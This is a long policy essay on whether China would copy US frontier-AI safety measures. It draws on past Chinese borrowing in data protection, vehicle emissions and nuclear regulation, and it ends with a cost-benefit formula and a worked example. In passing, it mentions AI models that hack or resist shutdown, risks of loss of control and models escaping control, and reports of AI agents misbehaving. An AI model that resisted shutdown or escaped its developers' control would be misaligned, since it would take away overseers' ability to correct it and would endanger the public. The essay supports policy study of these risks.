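The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data and imposes duties on anyone who handles it. It took effect on 25 May 2018. According to Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Data Privacy*, China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) took effect on 1 November 2021, just under three and a half years later.

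China took much longer if one counts from its first attempt to copy Europe. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (Li and Chen, 2023) traces China's general privacy law back to a bill that the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua drafted for a government office in 2005. The bill's principles and individual rights resembled those in the GDPR's 1995 predecessor. Over the next decade, China handled privacy partly through consumer law, an approach that the US influenced considerably. Lawmakers then chose the European model for the general law.

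The best evidence that the PIPL copied the GDPR is that both laws apply to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people inside the territory or analyse their behaviour. The European Commission proposed this wording in 2012, and Li and Chen found no such wording in Chinese legislation before the 2020 draft of the PIPL. The two laws also share a definition of personal data, rights to see, correct, delete and move it, and a duty to assess risks in advance. The general principles they share, such as collecting no more data than necessary, are weaker evidence because many of them go back to the OECD's 1980 guidelines, which both laws could have drawn on.

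The Chinese drafters changed the parts that would have limited the state. The GDPR requires independent supervisory authorities, but the PIPL gives the leading role to the internet regulator, the CAC, which is also a Communist Party office for cyberspace. The CAC was one of the law's two principal drafters, according to NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. It gained authority from a law it had helped to write, during what DigiChina's *Personal Data, Global Effects* calls a turf war with the Ministry of Public Security.

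The CAC also controls the main routes for sending personal data abroad. A company has to pass a CAC security assessment, obtain a certificate under CAC rules or use the CAC's standard contract. It also needs each person's separate consent, whereas under the GDPR consent can sometimes be enough by itself. China relaxed these requirements somewhat in March 2024.

State bodies must also follow the law, but on easier terms. They need not tell people about data processing if doing so would hinder their duties (*Personal Information Protection Law of China*, translation in China Justice Observer, 2021). A company that seriously breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its turnover, while a state body faces an order to correct the problem and discipline for the staff responsible.

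Jia (2024) argues in *Authoritarian Privacy* that China's leaders passed privacy laws mainly to protect their legitimacy. Data scandals had angered the public, and the leadership could present itself as a guardian against criminals, greedy companies and careless local governments while keeping its own surveillance powers. Li and Chen compare the GDPR's role to a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft uses a planet's pull to speed towards its own destination. In their account, Chinese drafters took a mature template and some legitimacy from the European text and used both for Chinese ends.

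China has enforced its data protection laws, but mostly with warnings. Wang (2025), in *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World*, found 51 published penalty cases under the PIPL and the older Cybersecurity Law between August 2021 and the end of 2023. Local police handled 49 of them. Authorities issued 48 warnings and three fines: 8.026 billion yuan for the ride-hailing company DiDi, 50 million for the academic database CNKI and 30,000 for an individual. Both large fines came out of cybersecurity reviews, which suggests that regulators cared about national security at least as much as privacy. The actual number of cases is probably higher, because all the local cases came from two provinces and other provinces may not publish theirs.

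The industry ministry, MIIT, has been more active. Wang counted 1,233 cases in which it publicly named apps for mishandling personal data. Almost three quarters date from 2019 to 2021, and the PIPL was in force for only the last two months of that period. The new law therefore had little to do with the campaign, although officials may have acted in anticipation of it.

### Vehicle emissions

European emission standards limit the pollutants that new vehicles may produce, and each numbered stage is stricter than the last. China adopted these stages and kept their numbers. The table compares the dates for new truck models and for all new cars. The Chinese dates come from ChinaTrucks and from DieselNet's *China* page on cars.

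| Stage | EU | China, nationwide | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, Euro I | July 1992 | September 2000 | 8 years |
| Trucks, Euro II | October 1995 | September 2003 | 8 years |
| Trucks, Euro III | October 2000 | January 2008 | 7 years |
| Trucks, Euro IV | October 2005 | January 2010 (as scheduled) | 4 years |
| Cars, Euro 4 | January 2006 | July 2011 (petrol), January 2015 (diesel) | 5½ and 9 years |
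| Cars, Euro 5 | January 2011 | January 2018 | 7 years |
| Cars, Euro 6 | September 2015 | January 2021 (6a), July 2023 (6b) | 5 and 8 years |

The lag for cars did not shrink steadily, even though China was by then the world's largest car market. It was much shorter in Beijing. Cities can adopt a stage early with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, and Beijing introduced Euro 4 limits for cars in 2008 and limits based on Euro 5 in 2013, according to DieselNet. That put it about two years behind Europe. Beijing hosted the Olympics in 2008, when foreign visitors, as well as the national leaders who live there, would notice the city's air quality.

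China stopped simply following Europe at the sixth stage of its emission standards. Its limits and compliance procedures for cars are stricter than those of Euro 6, according to a guide to transport policy titled *China*. China has large cities on high plateaus, and its road tests cover altitudes up to 2,400 metres, while Europe's stop at 1,300, according to a comparison by the ICCT, a research organisation that works on clean transport. But testers divide the emissions measured above 1,300 metres by 1.8, which makes the Chinese rule more lenient on the highest roads. Regulators who adjust a rule in this way probably understand it, which fits learning better than copying for appearances.

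Industry and economic conditions could still slow the process. When the pandemic hurt car sales in 2020, ICCT (2021) argued against postponing the sixth stage and recommended helping dealers sell older stock before July. DieselNet lists the nationwide date as the following January, so the government seems to have allowed some extra time.

There is less evidence on real-world compliance than on the dates of the rules. In July 2013, Beijing began requiring road tests of complete heavy vehicles with portable instruments, to check that emissions did not greatly exceed the laboratory limits. The requirement became national for new truck models in October 2017, according to DieselNet's *China* page on heavy-duty engines. IGARR's *China* (2025) reports that in December 2025 China was also revising its definition of a defeat device, which is equipment or software that weakens pollution controls outside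 the test. These rules make cheating easier to catch, but they do not show how many vehicles on Chinese roads meet the limits.

### Nuclear safety

In nuclear power, China borrowed from an international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had issued codes of practice for nuclear plants in the late 1970s. China joined the agency in 1984 and set up a nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, the same year. Its officials studied the rules of several countries, including the US, France and Japan, then based China's technical requirements for choosing sites, designing and operating plants, and assuring quality directly on the IAEA codes. China adopted these rules roughly a decade after the IAEA issued its codes, but before the country's first nuclear power station started running in 1991.

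China probably had a practical motive for borrowing foreign nuclear rules. It was importing reactors, and a recognisable set of rules made it easier to work with foreign suppliers and reassure neighbours. Imported plants could follow the supplier country's standards as long as they also met China's safety regulations.

Foreign experts from the IAEA have since reviewed the regulator in 2010 (*Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China*), on a return visit in 2016, and again in 2025. A team of 24 carried out the latest review over 12 days, covering all types of facility (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*). The IAEA (2025) reported "significant progress", but the team also wanted China to hire more regulatory staff and update its regulations in step with IAEA standards (Energy Market Price, 2025). The quality-assurance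 regulation, HAF003, for example, has been in force since 1991, and China has only recently begun to revise it (Cisema, *China Signals Nuclear Market Expansion with HAF003 QA Reform*).

These reviews are limited evidence because China invites them, their language is diplomatic, and the team judges the regulator rather than certifying each reactor. Still, no comparable group of foreign officials has examined how China enforces its data law or its emission limits. On the available evidence, nuclear safety is the case where a borrowed rule was most fully put into practice.

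### Which features went with deep uptake

| | Data protection | Vehicle emissions | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | EU | EU | IAEA |
| Lag | 3½ years | 4 to 9 years | About a decade |
| Foreign trade as a motive | Weak | Plausible, for carmakers that export | Strong at first, for imported reactors |
| Harm visible to leaders | Data scandals | Smog in the capital | Mostly feared, not yet seen |
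| Agency that gained | CAC | Environment ministry | New nuclear regulator |
| Depth | Binding on companies, weak against the state | Binding, and later stricter than the source for cars | Binding, with repeated foreign review |

These three cases cannot show how often China borrows from foreign rules, because they were chosen as examples of borrowing. Foreign rules that Chinese officials read and ignored left no Chinese law to study. The cases are more useful for estimating what happens once Chinese authorities start drafting from a foreign model. A binding rule within about ten years is then more likely than not, and the authorities will rewrite any part that restricts the central government.

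In all three cases an agency gained power or a larger role. This may be close to a requirement for borrowing, but the cases cannot prove it because all three are successes. Visible harm seems to speed up borrowing, as Beijing's early car standards suggest, but China adopted nuclear rules without having had a nuclear accident. Foreign trade helped in some cases but was not essential in data protection.

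A scandal led China to strengthen its initially weak rules on gene editing. Before 2018, China relied mainly on administrative rules and ethical guidelines, according to Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*. In November 2018, the researcher He Jiankui announced that he had helped a couple have gene-edited babies. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, says the ability to enforce the rules still varies widely between regions and institutions. Frontier AI in China looks more like gene editing before 2018 than like nuclear power, because most of its safety rules for extreme risks are still voluntary.

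These cases don't raise the earlier odds that the American example caused Chinese AI practice. The main source was European or international in all three. In privacy, where American ideas competed, Chinese lawmakers preferred the model that came as a complete binding statute. The cases also involve governments copying laws, whereas a company can copy another company's policy without a ministry acting. If anything, the cases raise the odds of the European explanation for DeepSeek's risk policy.

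### When China went first

China also regulates without a foreign model to follow. Sheehan points out that in 2021 and 2022 it became the first country to put into effect detailed, binding rules on some common uses of AI. The rules on recommendation algorithms include a ban on excessive price discrimination, in which an app charges some customers more than others. The rules on synthetic media forbid content that violates a person's rights to their own likeness or harms the "nation's image". A 2023 draft on generative AI would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which Carnegie Endowment (2023) considered a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots.

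When China wrote its deepfake rules, the US had no comparable federal law to copy, and Chinese officials were reacting to problems in Chinese apps. Beijing can therefore act on AI for its own reasons when it considers a danger pressing, which makes it harder to show that a Chinese rule would not exist without US influence. If models that hack or resist shutdown come to seem as urgent as deepfakes did, Chinese regulators might write rules regardless of what Washington or California has done.

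Influence may also have run from China to the United States. Sheehan cites a Reuters report from April 2023 that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was pushing for American AI rules after China had released its draft. The sequence alone does not show that the draft caused the push.

### Rivalry, secrecy and speed

Borrowing is harder when the source is a rival. China gave up little strategic advantage by adopting European exhaust limits, but limiting its strongest AI models could look like a concession to the country that is restricting its access to chips. Rivals can still cooperate on safety, though. US policy is to deny nuclear exports to CGN, a large Chinese state nuclear company, by default, according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Yet the IAEA's 2025 review team in Beijing included an expert from the US. The IAEA gave both countries a way to cooperate without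 either adopting the other's national rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent body with agreed standards and regular inspections.

Secrecy makes AI rules harder to check. An inspector can fit instruments to a truck and drive it, and nuclear regulators can show foreign colleagues their procedures. Most of the equivalent evidence about a frontier model stays inside the company.

The largest difference is speed. Emission rules that arrived seven years late could still clean up the next generation of cars, because engines change slowly and people keep their vehicles for years. In frontier AI, GLM-5.3 was openly released less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026. With the shortest lag in the emissions table, four years, a Chinese law modelled on the American restriction would arrive in 2030.

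## What makes Chinese developers and officials willing to follow

A Chinese company can copy an American practice within weeks if its managers want to, while a ministry that wants to usually needs years. In the autumn of 2026, the signs of willingness were mixed. In September, China's commerce ministry denounced an American proposal to slow AI development. Less than three months later, DeepSeek published a policy that restricts the release of its strongest models.

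### Reasons to follow

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently spoken in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Both stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Liang seems sincere about AGI, at least, since a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed him as devoted to building it in private as in public, according to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026).

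Public statements are easy to make, and wanting to build AGI can make a developer hurry as easily as take care. But Z.ai, DeepSeek and Tencent have also acted, and Tencent weakened its model in the same month that its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned about hacking ability. Outsiders cannot tell how much these three men's worries contributed to their companies' decisions.

Chinese developers are used to taking ideas from American ones, though concern about AI risk does not necessarily lead them to American methods. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a US think tank, told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers. American companies work on the hard problems of security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), and the Chinese companies think they can build on the results. A company with this attitude will readily adopt a finished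 test or training method but has less reason to pay for its own safety research.

A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* argues that Chinese companies let Silicon Valley define what the frontier is. As an example, the contributor says Chinese laboratories started pursuing coding ability after Anthropic called coding the key to AI that improves itself. This example is about capability, so it only indirectly supports the idea that Chinese companies would follow American ones on safety.

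Foreign customers give Chinese developers a commercial reason to look careful. Moonshot describes its goals as AGI and globalisation, according to Chorzempa. After it released Kimi K3, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested possible sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A favourable report from an outside evaluator might reassure a foreign bank worried by this news. It would do less to satisfy Washington, where much of the argument concerned whether Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

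Officials also care about China's reputation. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first responded coldly to American requests to discuss AI safety, but agreed to talk after realising that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead and that talking had little downside. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A government that wants to speak for developing countries gains more from a UN text than from an American one. Concern for reputation therefore explains signing agreements better than it explains delaying launches, and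 it does not particularly favour American rules.

Expert advisers are probably the main way foreign ideas could reach Chinese law. In 2019 Zhang Xinbao, a law professor at Renmin University, led a group of experts that drafted a personal information law. ChinaFile reports that he then took part throughout the legislative process, and that the 2021 law somewhat resembles his draft. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety. Researchers at his laboratory already use foreign test methods.

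These advisers and their readers can easily follow the American debate. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Western essays on AI's dangers circulate freely in China, and large technology and finance outlets cover them. But access to officials can also weaken rules. When the internet regulator proposed very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, scholars held roundtables and published objections, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version adopted many of the experts' suggestions.

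### Reasons to hold back

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when China seems behind and tightens it when China seems strong. The softer rules of 2023 fit this cycle. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, titled her analysis of those rules with a Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second of seven bodies to sign the rules, and in China the order of signatures is one measure of a ministry's influence.

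If this account is right, Beijing's willingness to restrict AI depends mainly on how strong Chinese companies and the Chinese economy look, and an American safety law changes neither. Since 2025 Chinese AI companies have been successful while the economy has been weak, so the pattern no longer gives a clear prediction. In early November 2026 the planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The agency is responsible for growth, so it would be unlikely to volunteer for this if it expected the standards to hold the industry back much.

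Existing regulation also makes Chinese developers less likely to adopt voluntary American practices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories have so many obligations to their own government that they do little voluntary testing for frontier risks. Required filings leave their staff less time for it. American laboratories have historically had few legal obligations and have put a lot of effort into voluntary tests.

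Open weights are both a business strategy and a government policy. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it replaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference the next day to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". A Chinese company that copied Anthropic and kept its best model private would give up its main way of winning users and go against Xi's call for open source. Removing dangerous skills before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did three months after K3's release, avoids both problems.

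Many Chinese officials and commentators also suspect that American safety warnings are meant to hold China back. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation and a wider American lead at the same time.

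Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, so it shows what officials are happy to see in print. A more independent observer, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that China was certainly not receptive to a slowdown on American companies' terms, because it saw the calls as an attempt to lock in the American lead.

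Chinese opinion does not appear to be uniformly hostile. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, in a later article that Carnegie summarises, found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, much as people in the US were. DeepSeek also listed loss of control among its own risks in December, despite the commerce ministry's attack.

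Sanctions do more lasting damage when they hit people who might pass on safety ideas, as the March 2025 listing of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants them to meet in third countries, where they need not fear that attending will make later travel harder. But China has restricted contact too. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that Beijing told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the US, and that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports.

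### The argument that Washington should regulate at home first

Some Chinese experts argue that if the US is really worried about frontier AI, it should strengthen its own rules before asking anything of China. The fullest account is Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026), written by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries' experts. Chinese participants say the US basically has no AI regulation and ask why it presents itself as the leader on safety. Americans answer that California has SB 53 and that existing federal consumer protection and cybersecurity rules also cover AI.

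Chinese experts' complaints that the US has no rules might encourage supporters of American legislation, but there are three reasons to doubt that China would follow if the US adopted some.

Existing American rules have had little visible effect on the argument. SB 53 had been in force for four months when the Geopolitechs article appeared, and Chinese participants were still saying that the US had no significant regulation. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order that added a voluntary 30-day review of models before release, but the official Chinese reaction to Amodei in September was no more favorable. This is a weak test, because a state law and a voluntary review are not the national regulation that the Chinese experts say is missing. Those experts could also point to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that September that AI companies can regulate themselves.

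Geopolitechs also records no promise from the experts that China would adopt similar rules if the US went first. Many Chinese experts believe their country already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance. They would see a new federal law as the US catching up with China, and would see no reason to copy it.

Finally, Chinese experts have objections that a domestic American law would not remove. They distrust safety proposals from a government that restricts China's access to chips. They worry that joint testing could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. They also doubt that American commitments would survive a change of president or a hostile Congress.

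The argument is therefore mostly a debating point, and it adds little to the case that Chinese developers and officials would follow US domestic rules. It may still matter in practice, because a Chinese official who dislikes an American proposal can easily reply that the US has no federal law of its own. Passing one would remove that reply. The doubt that American commitments will last also suggests that a statute would impress Chinese experts more than an executive order or a company promise, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. Thompson often hears Americans make a similar excuse, that the US cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

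### Where the 2026 talks stand

The first official talks on AI between the US and China, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The US sent technical experts, while China sent mostly diplomats. The two governments held no more official talks for two years. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Bessent expected it to begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In early September, Xiao was still urging both governments to move quickly.

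At their next summit, in Washington in late September, the two presidents agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round of talks is due in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House wanted to call the subject "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but its spokesman kept referring to an "artificial intelligence" dialogue.

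The US-China talks make it politically safer for Chinese experts to work with American ones, and may give China a practical reason to adopt one American practice, mandatory incident reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. If China wrote reporting rules for this purpose, the US would have influenced them through negotiation, and California's reporting deadlines might be a convenient starting point.

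Chinese experts have set limits on what such cooperation can include. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and on methods for testing models, but only if they are mutual. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" review and compliance frameworks that the US had defined alone. Xiao also sees a weakness on the Chinese side, because Beijing has not published a clear agenda of its own and the US has therefore proposed many of the topics.

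She also advised both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. In November, Washington instead tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. China still promised greater cooperation on AI in its statement after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. This suggests that sanctions don't end China's willingness to cooperate, although the promise may have had little to do with safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing needs Trump's goodwill to prevent more export controls.

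### Which American measures are easiest to copy

An American measure can take several forms, and copying each one requires something different. The table lists what Chinese companies and officials have adopted so far, whether or not the American example was the cause.

| Form | Chinese uptake so far | What helps it spread | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | DeepSeek's policy; Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | A single company can adopt it | Secret thresholds leave little to copy |
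| Statute | No equivalent law; a draft export rule uses the same computing threshold as California | Full, binding text | No Chinese body is ready to run it |
| Summit pledge | Three companies signed the Seoul text; seventeen signed a domestic one | An alliance can reissue it under its own name | Companies sign and change nothing |
| Open test software | Shanghai AI Laboratory uses Inspect, which is British | A laboratory can run it privately | Bad results need not lead to action |
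| Release decision | Four companies delayed, weakened or withheld models | Rivals see it at once | Outsiders read it as an attempt to stay ahead |

Chinese developers and officials probably resist test software the least. Chinese experts who worry about joint testing mainly fear inspections that would give foreigners access to a model's weights and training data, but a laboratory can download tests, run them on its own computers and keep the results private. Sheehan thinks the US should help improve the testing that China does for its own reasons, though he warns that learning to test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it.

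A framework is almost as easy to copy if it contains enough detail. If an American company names the dangers it tests for but keeps secret the results that would make it stop, a Chinese reader learns little beyond its vocabulary. DeepSeek's summary also leaves out the results that would make it stop. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a precise description of a dangerous biological skill could help someone acquire it. Companies could still publish more about who decides, when they test and what happens after a bad result.

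The way a company presents its framework also affects how willing Chinese developers and officials are to follow it. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one in which the US has a commanding lead in AI and one in which China keeps pace and the result is "authoritarian AI leadership". ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the paper as dogmatic. A Chinese manager who wants to adopt Anthropic's safety rules would have reason not to mention their source. Researchers at Fudan University have studied Anthropic's "AI safety narrative" as part of the company's long-term positioning, as one would study a competitor's strategy.

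Release decisions spread quickly because other developers can see them and may have the same problem within months. But they can encourage rivalry as well as caution. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it, according to ChinaFile. Chinese security companies worried about their defences and also wanted their own offensive tools. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that winners and losers would depend on who took the lead in building a new generation of "offensive and defensive systems". An American company that restricts a model could reduce this rivalry by sharing what it found with foreign defenders, including Chinese ones, although US export controls might prevent this.

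Summit pledges are easy to sign, but the record since Seoul gives little reason to expect much from another. American support for a new pledge would also be harder to get. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

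Statutes are the slowest form to copy, but a Chinese version would bind every company it covered. Chinese scholars have drafted general AI laws that could include foreign provisions. One draft, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would hold developers liable for inadequate safety testing and impose a penalty of at least twelve months' wages on companies that retaliate against whistleblowers. Adding California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would take one sentence, but someone in government would have to receive and understand the reports. In data protection, the internet regulator was ready to take on the new powers. But for frontier AI, Singer and Sheehan could not name a lead agency in July 2025, and Xiao wrote fourteen months later that much of the expertise was still in companies and universities.

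## How much Chinese uptake adds to the value of a US measure

Some US safety measures are cheap enough to be worth taking even if no Chinese developer copies them. Others cost more than they achieve at home and make sense only if Chinese developers follow. A short formula helps to tell them apart:

V = D − C + S × q × (p₁ − p₀)

V is the measure's total value. D is its benefit in the US, such as the accidents it prevents, and C is its cost, including any ground that American companies lose to competitors. S is the benefit if Chinese developers adopt the measure fully, for instance because fewer people can misuse their models. The depth of adoption, q, runs from 0, when a company signs a pledge but changes nothing, to 1, when it carries out the measure in full. p₁ is the chance that Chinese developers adopt the measure if the US does, and p₀ is the chance that they adopt it anyway. Only the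 difference between p₁ and p₀ adds to the measure's value.

### A worked example

Suppose a measure has D = 8, C = 10, S = 30 and q = 0.5, all invented figures in arbitrary units. Its net domestic value is 8 − 10 = −2. Chinese adoption at depth q would be worth 30 × 0.5 = 15, which the formula multiplies by the extra chance of adoption.

| p₁ − p₀ | Value of Chinese uptake | Total value |
|---|---|---|
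| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.13 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 4.5 | +2.5 |

The measure breaks even when p₁ − p₀ equals (C − D) / (S × q), which here is 2/15, or about 0.13. If Chinese developers adopt the measure half as deeply, p₁ − p₀ has to be twice as large to break even.

If D rises to 12 and everything else stays the same, the measure is worth +2 even with no Chinese uptake, and any uptake adds to that.

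### Measures worth taking whatever China intends

Advocates sometimes call a safety measure "no-regret", meaning that it is worth taking whatever China intends. This is true only if D alone exceeds C. The measure qualifies with D = 12 but not with D = 8, even when p₁ − p₀ is 0.30 and its total value is positive. In that case it may still be worth taking, but its value depends on Chinese uptake, so its advocates should state their estimate of p₁ − p₀.

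Most disclosure rules probably pass. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists typical demands on the biggest companies: publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, test whether the models could cause mass casualties, report bad results to the government, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It calls these "relatively cheap asks". If that is right, D does not have to be large.

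There is also some evidence that carelessness sets developers back. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A measure that prevented some of these problems would offset part of the burden it imposes. But it would have to change how a company trains and contains its models, which a duty to publish a policy might not do.

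Other proposals need more participants. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out three steps. The first gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a company so they can check that it follows its own safety practices. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic has committed to it. The second, shared limits on the pace of development among companies in democracies, needs government support, partly because some of that coordination is legally difficult. The third, an agreement with authoritarian governments, is worth almost nothing unless they keep to it, so it is not a no-regret measure.

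The label can also hide a dependence on China. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that both countries publish their research on alignment and on controlling models. It suggests that the US might want to share some safety practices even if China publishes nothing in return. Its reason is that Chinese models might then be less likely to escape control, perhaps because Chinese developers build the research into models that anyone can download. That benefit depends on Chinese developers using the research, even if China doesn't reciprocate. I still think sharing is a good bet. The US gives up little by publishing if, as the think tank argues, safety techniques give no lasting competitive advantage. And nobody in China can use a technique that an American company keeps secret, unless they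 steal or rediscover it.

### What the simple formula leaves out

**Delay.** The formula gives adoption next month and adoption in three years the same value. Suppose a practice matters for 24 months before models change so much that it needs replacing, and its benefit is spread evenly over that time. If Chinese developers adopt it after four months, roughly as long as Z.ai took after Anthropic restricted Mythos, S falls from 30 to 25 and the break-even point rises from 0.13 to 0.16. If they adopt it after twelve months, S is 15 and the break-even point is 0.27. If uptake has to wait for a Chinese law, and the law takes as long as earlier borrowed ones did, S is zero and the measure's domestic benefits alone have to justify it. An even spread probably undervalues late adoption, since later models will be more dangerous, but a practice designed for this year's models may also be useless against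 them.

**Competitive loss.** Part of C is larger if China does not follow. Call R the ground that American companies would recover if Chinese developers accepted the same constraint in full. C should then be the cost on the assumption that Chinese conduct does not change, and R joins S in the last term:

V = D − C + (S + R) × q × (p₁ − p₀)

If R is 4 of the 10 units of cost, the break-even point falls from 0.13 to 0.12. If the whole cost is competitive, it falls to 0.10. The prospect of Chinese uptake therefore does little to justify an expensive measure, and the size of the cost matters more.

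A company acting alone also loses customers, investors and researchers to its American rivals, as Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Sam Altman has said that slowing OpenAI's internal development put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Some of the losses that people attribute to Chinese competition are losses to other American companies. A US law would avoid these by binding every American developer.

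If a Chinese developer copies a US safety policy only on paper, the copy could even do harm, because it may satisfy customers or officials who would otherwise have asked for tests. Chinese developers might also copy a flaw in a US policy, such as the clause that lets OpenAI relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them.

The benefit from Chinese uptake depends on how much the US measure raises the chance that Chinese developers adopt the practice. In the worked example, if that chance is 60 percent with the measure and was already 50 percent for the developers' own reasons, the measure adds only 10 percentage points. The benefit is then 1.5 units and the total is −0.5. Multiplying by the full 0.6 would give a benefit of 9 and a total of +7, because it counts adoption that would have happened anyway.

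Advocates of different measures can also claim the same uptake. DeepSeek published one risk policy in December 2026. Supporters of California's law, New York's law and Anthropic's framework could each cite it as evidence that their measure had an effect of 0.3, together claiming 0.9 of an adoption. It is safer to estimate the combined effect of all the American measures, and then how much a new one would add.

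### The argument that restraint hands China the lead

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A few days later President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the US lose its competitive edge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the administration's whole turn towards deregulation to its wish to prevail over China.

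In the formula's terms, these officials think C is very large and p₁ is about zero. If they are right about both, only a measure with a very large benefit at home is worth taking.

Some advocates of caution share part of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. In its paper on the year 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape its rules and norms. If that is true, a measure that makes the US lose its lead also lowers p₁, because Chinese developers would have less reason to look to American companies as models.

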